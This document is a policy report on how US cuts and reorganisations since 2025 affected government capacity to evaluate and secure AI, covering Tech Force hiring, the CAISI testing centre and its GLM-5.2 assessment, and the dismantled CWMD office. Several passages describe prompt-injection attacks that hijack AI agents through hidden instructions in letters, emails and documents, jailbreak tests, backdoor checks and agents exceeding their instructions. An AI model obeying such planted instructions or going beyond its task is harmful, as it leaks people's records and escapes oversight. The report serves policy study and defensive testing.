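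Two centres in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also did work relevant to AI. The Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center combined what different agencies knew about hackers. The Foreign Malign Influence Center did the same for foreign propaganda, including the AI-generated material that Russia spread before the 2024 election. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced that she would move their core functions into other parts of her office. She considered the influence centre redundant and accused the previous administration of using it to justify censorship.

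Many people in that office were on loan from other intelligence agencies and could return to them, so the government as a whole probably lost fewer people than the office did. The larger risk is to coordination. The NSA might notice a foreign group using a stolen AI model while the FBI hears from one of its victims, and someone has to see both reports to connect them. Analysts may still do this from their new units. Gabbard also closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the intelligence agencies' long-range forecasts, saying it had pursued a political agenda. Mahmood, who supports the administration, wants the government to do more forecasting of AI, so even the administration's allies might miss having a group that does this work, though they might not miss its conclusions.

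*America Exposed* (2025), a report by the political reform group Issue One, describes the closure of the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the State Department's counter-disinformation office as deliberate retreats from defence. The administration again defended the closures on free speech grounds. Attorney General Pam Bondi said that closing the task force would free resources for more pressing work and prevent abuses by prosecutors, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the State office of censoring Americans. The task force had warned social media companies about foreign accounts, and such warnings become more useful as AI makes fake accounts cheaper to run and harder to spot. The report also forecasts widespread disruption to power grids, fuel supplies and hospitals within a single election cycle, but these two offices did little to prevent the kind of hacking that would cause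 it.

Rubio's reorganisation of the State Department in 2025 may have brought some gains. It split the cyber bureau, founded in 2022, and moved much of its security work to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, whose mission explicitly includes adversaries' use of AI as a weapon. According to Mahmood, the new bureau reportedly has five divisions, covering cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space and threat assessment, and works closely with the department's own intelligence analysts. Its size is uncertain, but Mahmood estimates that it has less than the 80 employees and $20.8 million the department requested for a predecessor in 2021. He also suspects that the bureau's lack of a statutory basis discourages hiring.

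The NSA kept most of its staff but lost its leaders. In April 2025 Trump dismissed its director, General Timothy Haugh, and its deputy director, Wendy Noble. The Pentagon did not explain Haugh's dismissal. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis highly critical of the administration from the Brennan Center, a liberal law institute, calls the dismissals a politically motivated purge but says the NSA largely escaped steep cuts. Press reports in 2025 described a plan to cut about 2,000 civilian employees, a modest share of an agency that probably employs tens of thousands.

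The dismissal of the NSA's director matters for AI because Trump's June 2026 order has the director decide which models count as covered frontier models. Engineers can still test models, but a director who has seen a predecessor dismissed without explanation may hesitate to make a decision that a well-connected company dislikes. Trump has since appointed General Joshua Rudd to lead the NSA and US Cyber Command, International Business Times UK reported, so the agency has a permanent head again.

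### In-house technology teams

18F was a consultancy inside the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing and property. From 2014, its engineers and designers helped other agencies buy and build software. In its first ten years, it completed 455 projects for 34 agencies, as well as work for the White House and Congress, according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025). Staff learned by email on 1 March 2025 that GSA was eliminating the office. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) reported that it had about 85 employees, while two employees told Nextgov/FCW it had about 90.

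Thomas Shedd, who ran GSA's technology arm, sent the email. He called 18F "non-critical" and cited a drive against "non-essential consulting", which GSA defined as work that only produces a report, research, coaching or an artifact. But 18F had also helped the IRS build Direct File, a free website for filing tax returns, and redesigned the Justice Department's site on disability rights. Elon Musk, who led DOGE, also objected to 18F on political grounds. He had announced weeks earlier that 18F was "deleted", and reposted a description of it as a "far left government computer office", according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025).

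18F's record gave better reasons for reform. GSA's inspector general found that in its early years the office broke federal rules and cost more than it earned in fees. In 2023 the inspector general found that agencies had received false assurances about the security of Login.gov, the government's sign-in service. Federal News Network attributes those assurances to 18F, but also thought the office had regained some of its customers' trust over roughly its last four years. In a statement quoted in *18f.org* (Willison, 2025), the dismissed staff pointed out that Shedd himself had called them "the gold standard" of civic technology. *GSA shutting down 18F was ‘retaliation’ by DOGE* (Heckman, 2025) reports that 80 of them appealed in May 2025, claiming that DOGE had targeted them unlawfully and that GSA had ignored the rules for layoffs. No decision appears to have followed.

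GSA also planned to cut the rest of its technology arm, which Shedd said would become "at least 50% smaller", FedScoop reported. That arm runs FedRAMP, which checks the security of cloud services, including AI services, before agencies use them. After a court order, GSA later withdrew the layoff notices it had sent to two other parts of the arm, according to Briefly's *GSA backs off planned layoffs within its technology team after court order*.

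The US Digital Service, founded in the same year as 18F, sent engineers from the White House to fix troubled government systems. On 20 January 2025 Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service and set up a temporary DOGE organisation within it. Some staff lost their jobs, and 21 resigned together that February, saying they would not use their skills to compromise government systems. The temporary organisation ended in July 2026, but the renamed service continued, as FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* explains. The government still has a central technology team, but many of its staff have changed and its reputation may make agencies wary of inviting it in.

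DOGE's work also created a security problem. In October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had broken privacy law by giving DOGE staff access to records on tens of millions of current, former and aspiring federal workers. She found no credible reason for the access. OPM has since withdrawn that access, and the ruling does not establish that any foreign government obtained the records.

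The US Digital Corps, a fellowship for young technologists, survived. It graduated its largest class yet in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The size of the class is limited evidence of rebuilding, because the fellowship lasts two years and most of the fellows probably joined in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

### The AI specialists hired under Biden

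In his 2023 order on AI, Biden told agencies to hire more people who understood the technology. They hired around 250 in the following year, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI. DHS announced its own hiring program, the AI Corps, in February 2024 with a goal of 50 experts, and had hired the first ten by that June. The experts were to help the department use AI safely in its own work, from investigations to disaster relief.

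Probation, which makes new federal employees easy to dismiss, usually lasts a year. If agencies hired the 250 specialists at an even pace from October 2023, about 165 of them were still in their first year when mass dismissals began in February 2025. Some of the others probably had little more protection, because people hired through special fast-track procedures can wait two years for full appeal rights. It is unclear how many specialists were dismissed or how many remain in the AI Corps.

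A federal court found that OPM had wrongfully fired about 25,000 probationary workers across the government. The administration was still appealing in August 2026, arguing that OPM had acted within its powers, according to Atkins's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* (2026). Other employees did get their jobs back. During the shutdown of autumn 2025, seven departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security, sent layoff notices to roughly 4,200 people, but a judge blocked the layoffs and the workers who had already left were reinstated, according to Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'*.

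Some supporters of the administration want it to be easier to dismiss government employees. Mahmood argues that strong job protections make managers reluctant to hire anyone unless they have to. He may be right, but weaker protections could also discourage candidates. An engineer who can earn more than twice as much at an AI company has less reason to join the government if the job might end within months.

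### Why the loss of technical staff is hard to see

When a security office closes, its warnings or reports stop. The effects of losing a team like 18F, whose 85 people left GSA in 2025, appear later and in other agencies. For example, a benefits agency might buy an AI agent to read claimants' letters. An experienced engineer might notice that hidden instructions in a letter could make the agent send out other people's records, and insist on a fix before the agency signs the contract. Without that engineer, the agency might sign and have no trouble for years. If an attacker then finds the flaw, investigators will probably blame the agency or the supplier without connecting the failure to the loss of 18F.

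Agencies seem to need this kind of help. Mahmood reports that they say a lack of expertise in AI and in buying commercial software is among their most pressing obstacles, and that some have delayed or abandoned AI agents because they lacked clear security guidance. A government training programme on buying AI had fewer than 15,000 registrations in 2024, when the Pentagon alone had 186,000 procurement staff. These shortages predate the cuts, so they are evidence both that technical advisers were valuable and that 18F and the Digital Service had never met the need.

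Proving that closing such a team did much harm is also difficult. 18F completed about 45 projects a year, a tiny part of all federal technology work, and an agency that hires its own engineers may not need its help. The loss of 16,500 IT workers is larger but is a poor measure of lost AI expertise, since it probably includes many people who ran help desks and maintained networks. Better evidence would come from comparing contractor spending and security failures at agencies that lost their advisers with those at similar agencies that didn't, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

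### The US Tech Force

OPM announced the Tech Force on 15 December 2025 to bring software engineers, data scientists and other technologists into government. MeriTalk noted in *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent* that the administration had by then shed much of its existing technical talent. In *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, the Federation of American Scientists describes OPM as "reversing course" on the workforce cuts and sees promise in its recruiting for many agencies at once.

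Jacobs reports in *The Trump administration wants Silicon Valley to fix federal tech* that most fellows are early in their careers and serve one or two years, on salaries of $150,000 to $200,000. Technology companies were to lend about 100 experienced managers to lead the fellows. OPM finds and assesses candidates, but each agency hires and pays its own fellows. Agencies can hire through Schedule A, which skips much of the usual ranking of applicants.

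OPM's director, Scott Kupor, says the government relies too heavily on contractors and has too little AI talent of its own. He told Fox Business in *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government* that he wants to place engineers inside the agencies instead of in one central office. He also wants a younger workforce, since only 7 percent of federal employees are under 30. These problems existed long before 2025, and 18F was never large enough to solve them.

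Hiring started slowly. By April 2026, OPM had sent agencies just over 700 vetted candidates, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. Agencies had hired roughly 200 by May, but only ten had started work. About 60 had started by June. In November, Kupor said that "just about 500 engineers" were working for agencies, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. The White House's figure of nearly 500 hires therefore probably refers to people who had already started work.

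Between June and November about 88 people started each month. At that pace the first cohort would reach its goal of 1,000 around May 2027, eight months late. The delay is not due to a lack of candidates. Kupor (2026) told agencies in a 2 June memo, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, that 1,829 qualified technology candidates were available from the Tech Force and other programmes. The Energy Department's chief information officer said that agencies take too long to bring in new staff even after finding them. Pete Waterman, who directs FedRAMP, wrote in a post that rules favouring veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult, and GSA temporarily put him on leave afterwards. Similarly, in the older Presidential Management Fellows programme, on average half of the finalists never got a federal job.

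Money may also affect where the fellows go. Congress has not given the programme its own budget, so an agency with spare funds can hire many fellows and a poorer one may get none. The Treasury's chief information officer said in April that he had recruited over 100, though it was unclear whether they had accepted offers. Mahmood wants Congress to provide $50 million, enough to cover about a third of the salaries. In July OPM told agencies to reserve positions for specialists in AI, data science and cybersecurity, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing* (2026), but the guidance included no funding.

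The Tech Force overlaps most with 18F and the Digital Service. Its listed projects include putting AI into use, developing applications, modernising data and improving online services. With 500 people, it is already much larger than 18F was. But 18F could help any agency that paid its fees, while Tech Force engineers work for the agency that hired them, so a small agency with no fellows still has no similar team to ask for help. The fellows are also mostly junior, and the first terms will end in spring 2028, perhaps just as those fellows have learned how their agencies work. LawAI suggests letting fellows move into permanent federal jobs without competing against outside applicants.

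The programme replaces much less of the security work. It doesn't investigate cyberattacks or track foreign propaganda, and its listed projects don't include testing frontier models. OPM added cybersecurity jobs in April because agencies asked for them, so the mix may change. OPM lists Commerce, Energy, War and Homeland Security among the participating departments, and all four have offices that need people who understand AI. Mahmood wants OPM to give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre preferential access to the fellows.

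Conflicts of interest could make it awkward for Tech Force members to assess AI models. The companies that support the Tech Force include OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, whose models the government may need to test. Employees they nominate must resign or take unpaid leave, but the Office of Personnel Management expects they can keep unvested shares, subject to a review of each case. A manager with unvested OpenAI shares could safely help modernise a tax system but shouldn't help decide whether an OpenAI model is dangerous, even though few people outside the company would know more about it.

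## Can the government test powerful AI models itself?

The government can test AI models for dangerous abilities, but it needs the developer's cooperation unless the model is free to download. CAISSI does most of this testing and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. It has never had much money, so the cuts did not cause its small size. In 2026, it lost two directors in three months and published very little after June. In October, the White House reportedly planned to take three of its senior officials.

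### How CAISSI gets access and what it tests

CAISI can't demand access to a model, so it signs voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Meta was not among these five developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the two older partnerships were continuing on updated terms.

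The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over a version with weaker safeguards or none. If the public version refused to write an attack, testers would learn little about whether it could write one, and an attacker who tricked the model or stole its weights might not face the same refusal. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes to work on national security risks from AI.

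CAISSI leads the government's unclassified tests. It concentrates on hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and also checks foreign models for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, where testers can ask questions whose correct answers are secret. But Trump's June 2026 order assigned the classified hacking benchmark to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and CAISSI's role in it is unclear.

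Developers have no duty to act on CAISSI's test results. NIST hopes for "voluntary product improvements". If CAISSI found that a model could break into a power company's network, the developer could strengthen the safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead anyway. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that other federal agencies don't have to listen to CAISSI either. CAISSI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, but Transformer found that the test results had little influence on what happened.

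### The GLM-5.2 assessment

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI needed no agreement with Z.ai to test it. CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its setup worked. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with American ones, whose abilities CAISI tested with some of their safeguards switched off.

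One of the hacking tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. CAISSI looks for 16 signs of success, which range from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses, and reports the percentage the model achieved. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. In PortBench, a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and hidden tests then check the new version.

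| Test (scores in percent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

GLM-5.2 scored 6 points below GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real faults in public code, but 36 points below it on PortBench, a private software test written by CAISSI. SWE-bench is public, so a model may have seen its problems during training. Some of the difference could also be because the tasks require different skills. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench CAISSI found it significantly worse than the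 older Opus 4.6. This is a good argument for the government having its own tests, since neither the developer's claims nor the best-known public test would have revealed the gap.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In June, anyone with enough computing power could therefore run a model that hacked about as well as a leading American model from four months earlier. Officials can use such comparisons to estimate how long defenders have before a new ability becomes freely available, though the delay may differ for the next model.

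GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISSI tried, with and without published "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISSI gave it, which involve building attacks without any stated bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISSI did not check whether those answers were correct, so it's unclear how much they would help someone make a weapon. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can also remove its refusals.

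CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent. Testers hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. Attacks tailored to the model by an automated system were more effective. GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American models.

None of these tests measured whether the model would go beyond its instructions without an attacker's encouragement, which is what worries many people about AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, explained in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Someone therefore has to examine every step, and there is still no standard way to do this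 inside or outside government.

The GLM-5.2 assessment also relied on tests and software built by others. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote ExploitBench, OpenAI developed SWE-bench Verified, and CAISI ran some of the tests with Inspect, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. Borrowing good tests is fine, but they don't stay useful for long. Every model in the table above scored 95 percent or more on all three mathematics tests in the assessment.

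CAISI finished the assessment 22 days after Z.ai released the model, so it could probably do a similar one within the 30 days of early access that the June order allows. Meeting that deadline would be harder if three companies submitted models in the same month.

### Too small, but not cut

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. IFP includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects, because CAISI was to spend the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026.

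CAISI is therefore too small, even though its budget has not been cut. Congress kept the centre's annual funding level, and the loan gave it more to spend in 2025 and 2026 than it had in 2024. Trump asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, which suggests he is not trying to defund the centre. CISA, by contrast, lost about a third of its staff.

CAISI's budget could still shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. The loan covered spending only until fiscal 2026 ended in September, and in November AP still reported CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year. Unless Congress grants the larger sum or CAISI finds money elsewhere, it will have a third less to spend than in 2026.

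CAISI's exact headcount is uncertain, but its budget allows a rough estimate. IFP assumes each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and similar costs, and adds further amounts for other overheads, contractors and computing. On those assumptions, $15 million would pay for about 33 people and $10 million for about 22. The real number could be higher if many staff earn less than IFP assumes or are on loan from other agencies.

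IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a basic version of the tasks in Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan, and $84 million for all of them. The higher figure depends on CAISI taking on a wide range of work, such as shaping international standards and helping to set up a centre where companies can share warnings about AI threats. Even the basic version costs far more than CAISI has. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", partly because it has to compete with companies for experts.

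Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with much more money. AP reported that its budget is about eight times CAISSI's, while Transformer wrote that it has almost six times CAISSI's funding and more than three times its staff. The ratios apparently differ because AP counted only the $10 million from Congress and Transformer included the loan. If so, both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

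The difference may have affected the results. Transformer reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' safety documents listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISSI. CAISSI may have found weaknesses that the companies left out because the US government wanted them kept secret. Both companies had credited CAISSI's testers with useful discoveries in 2025. The two institutes also share work, so the US gets some benefit from Britain's spending. But it would be awkward for the US government to depend on an ally to examine American models.

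Some people doubt that the government should do much more testing. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until earlier in 2026, has warned that overzealous testing could delay new models and hold back innovation. Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent evaluation firms. In the AP report, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role that leaves for government testers. Independent evaluators could do many of the routine tests, but an AI company can limit what they see or stop working with them, and most of them lack classified information.

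### A new mission and three directors

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed CAISSI's mission when he gave the centre, originally the AI Safety Institute, its second name in June 2025. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he complained at the time of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He gave the centre more responsibility for assessing foreign models and told it to help American companies innovate. But testing continued, and when the centre took its third name in autumn 2026, only the vocabulary appears to have changed.

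Its leadership has been less stable. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, and the White House forced him out after four days. Some officials thought the White House did this because of the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over later that month and resigned on 20 July. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason for his resignation.

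Arvind Raman became acting director of CAISI in addition to his job as director of NIST, which he had started three weeks earlier. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by 8 November. Other staff have also left CAISI, according to AP, though it is unclear how many.

CAISSI can keep testing models without a permanent director. In July it worked with the British institute to assess Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Transformer reported that CAISSI is widely thought to have some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But an acting director who also runs NIST has less time to negotiate with developers or argue for CAISSI when the White House decides what to do about a model. Burns's removal may also discourage other candidates from AI companies,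 where many of the people best qualified to be director work.

### When did CAISSI stop publishing?

In June 2026 administration officials reportedly told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The events that followed don't fit together easily.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISSI publishes an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on testing frontier models |
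| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports that officials have told CAISSI to stop publishing |
| 26 June | Senator Ted Budd asks the White House to let CAISSI publish |
| 17 July | CAISSI publishes the GLM-5.2 assessment |
| 13 August | Representative Ro Khanna complains that CAISSI's results are no longer public |
| 28 October | Scale AI publishes DualChem, a test it developed with CAISSI |
| 8 November | AP reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research |

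*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISSI to stop publishing while the administration put the June order into effect. CAISSI could continue testing models internally. White House officials had also told it to take down the announcement of its May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, though the story did not suggest that the agreements had ended.

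Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, supported the NSA's role in testing but wanted CAISI to continue its own work and publish as much as possible. He argued that its findings help other researchers and that its reports on DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

Three weeks later, CAISI published the GLM-5.2 assessment. CAISI (2026) says the assessment was completed on 8 July and released on 17 July, but the document includes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so someone was still editing it that day. Officials may have applied the halt only to American models, made an exception for a Chinese one after Budd's letter, or lifted the halt and later reimposed it. The administration has not explained which happened.

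The later reports fit better with the GLM-5.2 assessment if they refer to CAISSI's regular output rather than to every result. Khanna (2026) wrote that results were no longer being published, but quoted a finding from the joint test of Kimi K3 in the same letter. AP was broadly right in November, since CAISSI does not appear to have published another assessment of its own after 17 July. Its website still showed GLM-5.2 as its latest news item in late November.

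Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, so the benchmark doesn't contradict AP's report. Scale had agreed in February 2025 to work with CAISSI, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. DualChem has 600 questions about procedures that could have good or bad uses, such as making a particular molecule. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale reported that about 30 leading models answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and that the best answered about 67 percent correctly.

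Scale's researchers were more surprised that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a dangerous use. They expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This is useful information about safeguards, but DualChem took 20 months to appear. Scale's enthusiasm for the partnership is also partly self-interested, because it would like to build more such tests for the government.

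There are reasons to keep some of CAISSI's results secret. If CAISSI reported that one model was unusually good at attacking a certain kind of software, criminals would know which model to use. Developers might also share less if they expected embarrassing findings to become public. But these reasons hardly apply to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can test without the developer's help. Budd most wanted to see the assessments of those models.

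The halt was also supposed to last only while the administration implemented the order. By early August the White House had met its deadline to set up the voluntary testing framework, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, but it had not disclosed the framework's contents. Cairncross's office later refused to release key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). CAISI could have resumed publishing in August without revealing anything about the classified benchmark.

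### The planned move to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In a less specific AP account four weeks later, two former officials said the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same plan, but neither establishes that anyone has moved.

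A White House official told The Information that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The Mythos episode partly supports this, since CAISSI had tested Anthropic's model and still had little influence. But a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had already invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISSI about six months earlier. If they accepted, the White House was partly in charge when the problems arose, and a change of offices may not solve them.

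Supporters of the move expect it to give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Kratsios had already spoken in favour of more resources, so he could be a useful ally, but Congress would still have to provide most of the money. The centre might also lose some of its ability to run tests if its most senior people spent their time advising the White House, since three people could be about a tenth of its staff.

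Critics fear that political appointees could alter or play down a finding to please a technology company. No evidence has emerged that anyone has done so. But the White House has removed a director and reportedly decided what CAISI may publish, so it is reasonable to ask whether a tester could safely report bad results for a favoured company's model, or good results for Anthropic's. When CAISI published its scores and methods, outside researchers could repeat many of the tests and notice if something was wrong, which they can't do when results are given in a private briefing.

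## Who can judge whether a model helps people build weapons of mass destruction?

The government can judge fairly well whether a model helps people build nuclear weapons, because the Energy Department's laboratories have the secret data and most of the experts. Knowledge of chemical and biological weapons is spread across more offices. One of them, the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office in DHS, reported to President Biden in 2024 on what AI could mean for such weapons. Congress let DHS break up the office in spring 2026, and no other agency appears to have taken over its work on AI.

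### Why developers need the government's experts

Testers want to measure uplift, the extra help a model gives someone who already has a search engine and a library. A model that repeats textbook chemistry gives very little uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

Suppose a model writes a ten-step plan for making a known chemical agent and gets nine steps right. A grader who relies on published science would score it at 90 percent, but that score doesn't measure how dangerous the plan is. The plan is much more dangerous if any chemistry student could correct the tenth step than if real weapons programmes spent years stuck on it. The tester has to know which is true, and the evidence comes largely from old weapons programmes, defensive research and intelligence about other countries' attempts. If a model gives a detail that no published source contains, a civilian grader would probably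 mark it wrong or overlook it, while an expert with a security clearance might recognise it as the most important part of the answer.

The law also limits how much testing a company can do alone. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company. An AI developer therefore can't freely write its own answer key for a test on nuclear weapons. It can instead give its model to government testers, who report back in general terms.

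Far more of the science behind chemical and biological weapons is public, so developers can hire their own chemists and virologists. Those experts usually don't know what hostile states can already do or why earlier attempts failed. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s but never carried out an effective attack with them. Someone who has studied such failures in detail can better judge whether a model would have made the difference.

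In his Hyperdimensional essay *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025), Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, argues that the federal government needs a "robust capacity" to evaluate whether models could help determined attackers cause catastrophes. He also notes that nearly all the institute's staff were still on probation in early 2025. Dismissing them would have destroyed the institute, now called CAISI, but the mass dismissal he feared did not happen.

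### What CWMD told the president

The first Trump administration created the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) at the Department of Homeland Security in 2018 by combining two existing offices. In early 2025 it had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. It mostly lent detection equipment to local authorities, trained emergency workers and ran BioWatch, a network that samples the air for biological agents in 32 metropolitan areas.

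Biden's 2023 order on AI required DHS to study how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CWMD wrote the resulting report, which DHS published in June 2024. Its main finding was that AI would make weapons development easier for all kinds of people, including those with little expertise. Mary Ellen Callahan, who then led CWMD, told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that the office had concentrated on chemical and biological weapons because AI was further along in those fields and some models already contained relevant formulas. The Energy Department was writing a separate classified report on nuclear and radiological threats.

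CWMD recommended that agencies agree on a common approach and that the government develop new guidelines for handling sensitive scientific data. It also proposed a "safe harbour" that would let people report problems to the government without fear of prosecution. This would cover a researcher who accidentally used AI to design something dangerous, or a supplier who noticed a suspicious order. Callahan thought this protection might need new rules, but she did not ask for new powers over AI developers. She preferred to start with voluntary commitments and existing laws, such as export controls.

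Her office also wanted to help developers with "pathway defeat", finding points where they or the authorities could stop someone from turning an idea into a weapon. Developers could prevent a model from supplying a new formula, for instance, or a laboratory supplier could later refuse an order. To choose those points well, someone has to know which steps an attacker can't easily avoid.

Callahan told Nover that studying AI had left her "more sanguine", partly because making a weapon remained physically hard and partly because AI was at an early stage. Making a weapon may still be physically hard, but the second reason was much weaker two years later, when developers had begun to treat their own models as capable of helping people make known weapons.

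### How DHS broke up the office

CWMD's legal position was already weak before Trump returned to office. In October 2023 its authorisation was due to expire within two months, and hundreds of employees risked losing their jobs, according to Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office’s salvation* (2023). The House voted unanimously to renew the authorisation, but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, held up the renewal in the Senate. The office survived, but without a lasting solution.

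Revolving Door Project's *Agency Breakdown Department of Homeland Security DHS* (2026), a critical account of the administration, dates DOGE's interest in the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) to 19 February 2025, when DOGE employee Edward Coristine joined DHS and began to target the office's programme for detecting biological agents. The administration's budget request that May proposed eliminating CWMD.

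DHS couldn't dismantle CWMD on its own authority. Since fiscal 2007, Congress has included a clause in the department's funding law that stops it from using its general power to reorganise without explicit permission. Painter's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) explains that the administration asked for an exception so that it could dismantle the office and move its functions elsewhere in DHS. The House Appropriations Committee supported the elimination, and the act of 30 April 2026 included the exception. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, had introduced a bill in February to keep the office authorised until 28 February 2027, but congress.wiki's *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* (2026) shows no progress after its introduction.

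DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) worked normally, or nearly so, while its future was in doubt. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* counts 1,020 operations, training sessions and other events in 48 states and territories in 2025. Coyle's *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026) reports that the office no longer existed by mid-May 2026.

| CWMD's work | Who has it now | Value for judging AI models |
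|---|---|---|
| Radiation detectors at borders | Customs and Border Protection | Little |
| Training for emergency workers | FEMA, the disaster agency | Little |
| New systems for detecting biological threats | DHS's Science and Technology Directorate | Some, because it employs relevant scientists |
| Coordination across DHS | A civil service coordinator, in place of an assistant secretary | Could bring experts together |
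| Study of AI and weapons | No clear successor | Direct |

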